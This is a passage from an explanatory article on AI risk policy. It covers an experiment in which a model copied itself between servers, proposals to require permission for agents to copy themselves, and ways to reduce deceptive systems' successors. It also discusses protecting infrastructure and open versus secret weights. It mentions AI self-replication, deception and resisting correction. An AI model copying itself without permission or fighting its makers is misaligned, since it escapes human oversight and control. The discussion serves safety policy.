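Slowing research or limiting chips would do little about self-replicating systems that already exist. The model that copied itself from server to server in Palisade's experiment runs on one chip, so a limit of eight would not have stopped it. A chip limit might also encourage developers to make small models more capable, and those are the easiest to copy and hide.

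Müller and colleagues instead propose barriers that stop AI systems from reproducing freely, and want people to treat variants of a model as genetic material. Developers might need permission before an agent could start new copies of itself, and might have to track modified versions much as laboratories track dangerous microbes. Müller and colleagues also want to change what selection rewards, so that deceptive systems leave fewer successors. None of this would stop a company from setting off an intelligence explosion inside its own data centre, where it authorises every copy.

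Lee's preferred remedy is to protect the physical world. Power plants and pipelines would run on networks with no connection to the internet, people would keep control of military drones, and self-driving cars might have a manual override. These measures would help against either danger and against human hackers, so they are worth taking even if Lee is right that both dangers are exaggerated. They would do less against an AI that worked through people with legitimate access.

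A government worried about only one of these dangers could easily make the other worse. When a leading developer publishes its model's weights, rivals catch up sooner and a single project is less likely to dominate, but anyone can then modify the model and set it to copy itself. Keeping the weights secret makes replication harder but lets one company's lead grow.

Both dangers would shrink if developers could reliably give AI the goals they intended. An AI that accepted correction would not fight its makers, and one that respected limits on copying would not spread without permission. Getting one system's goals right might be enough if that system were going to decide the future, but if many developers build AI, some could still get the goals wrong, so controls on copying would still matter.
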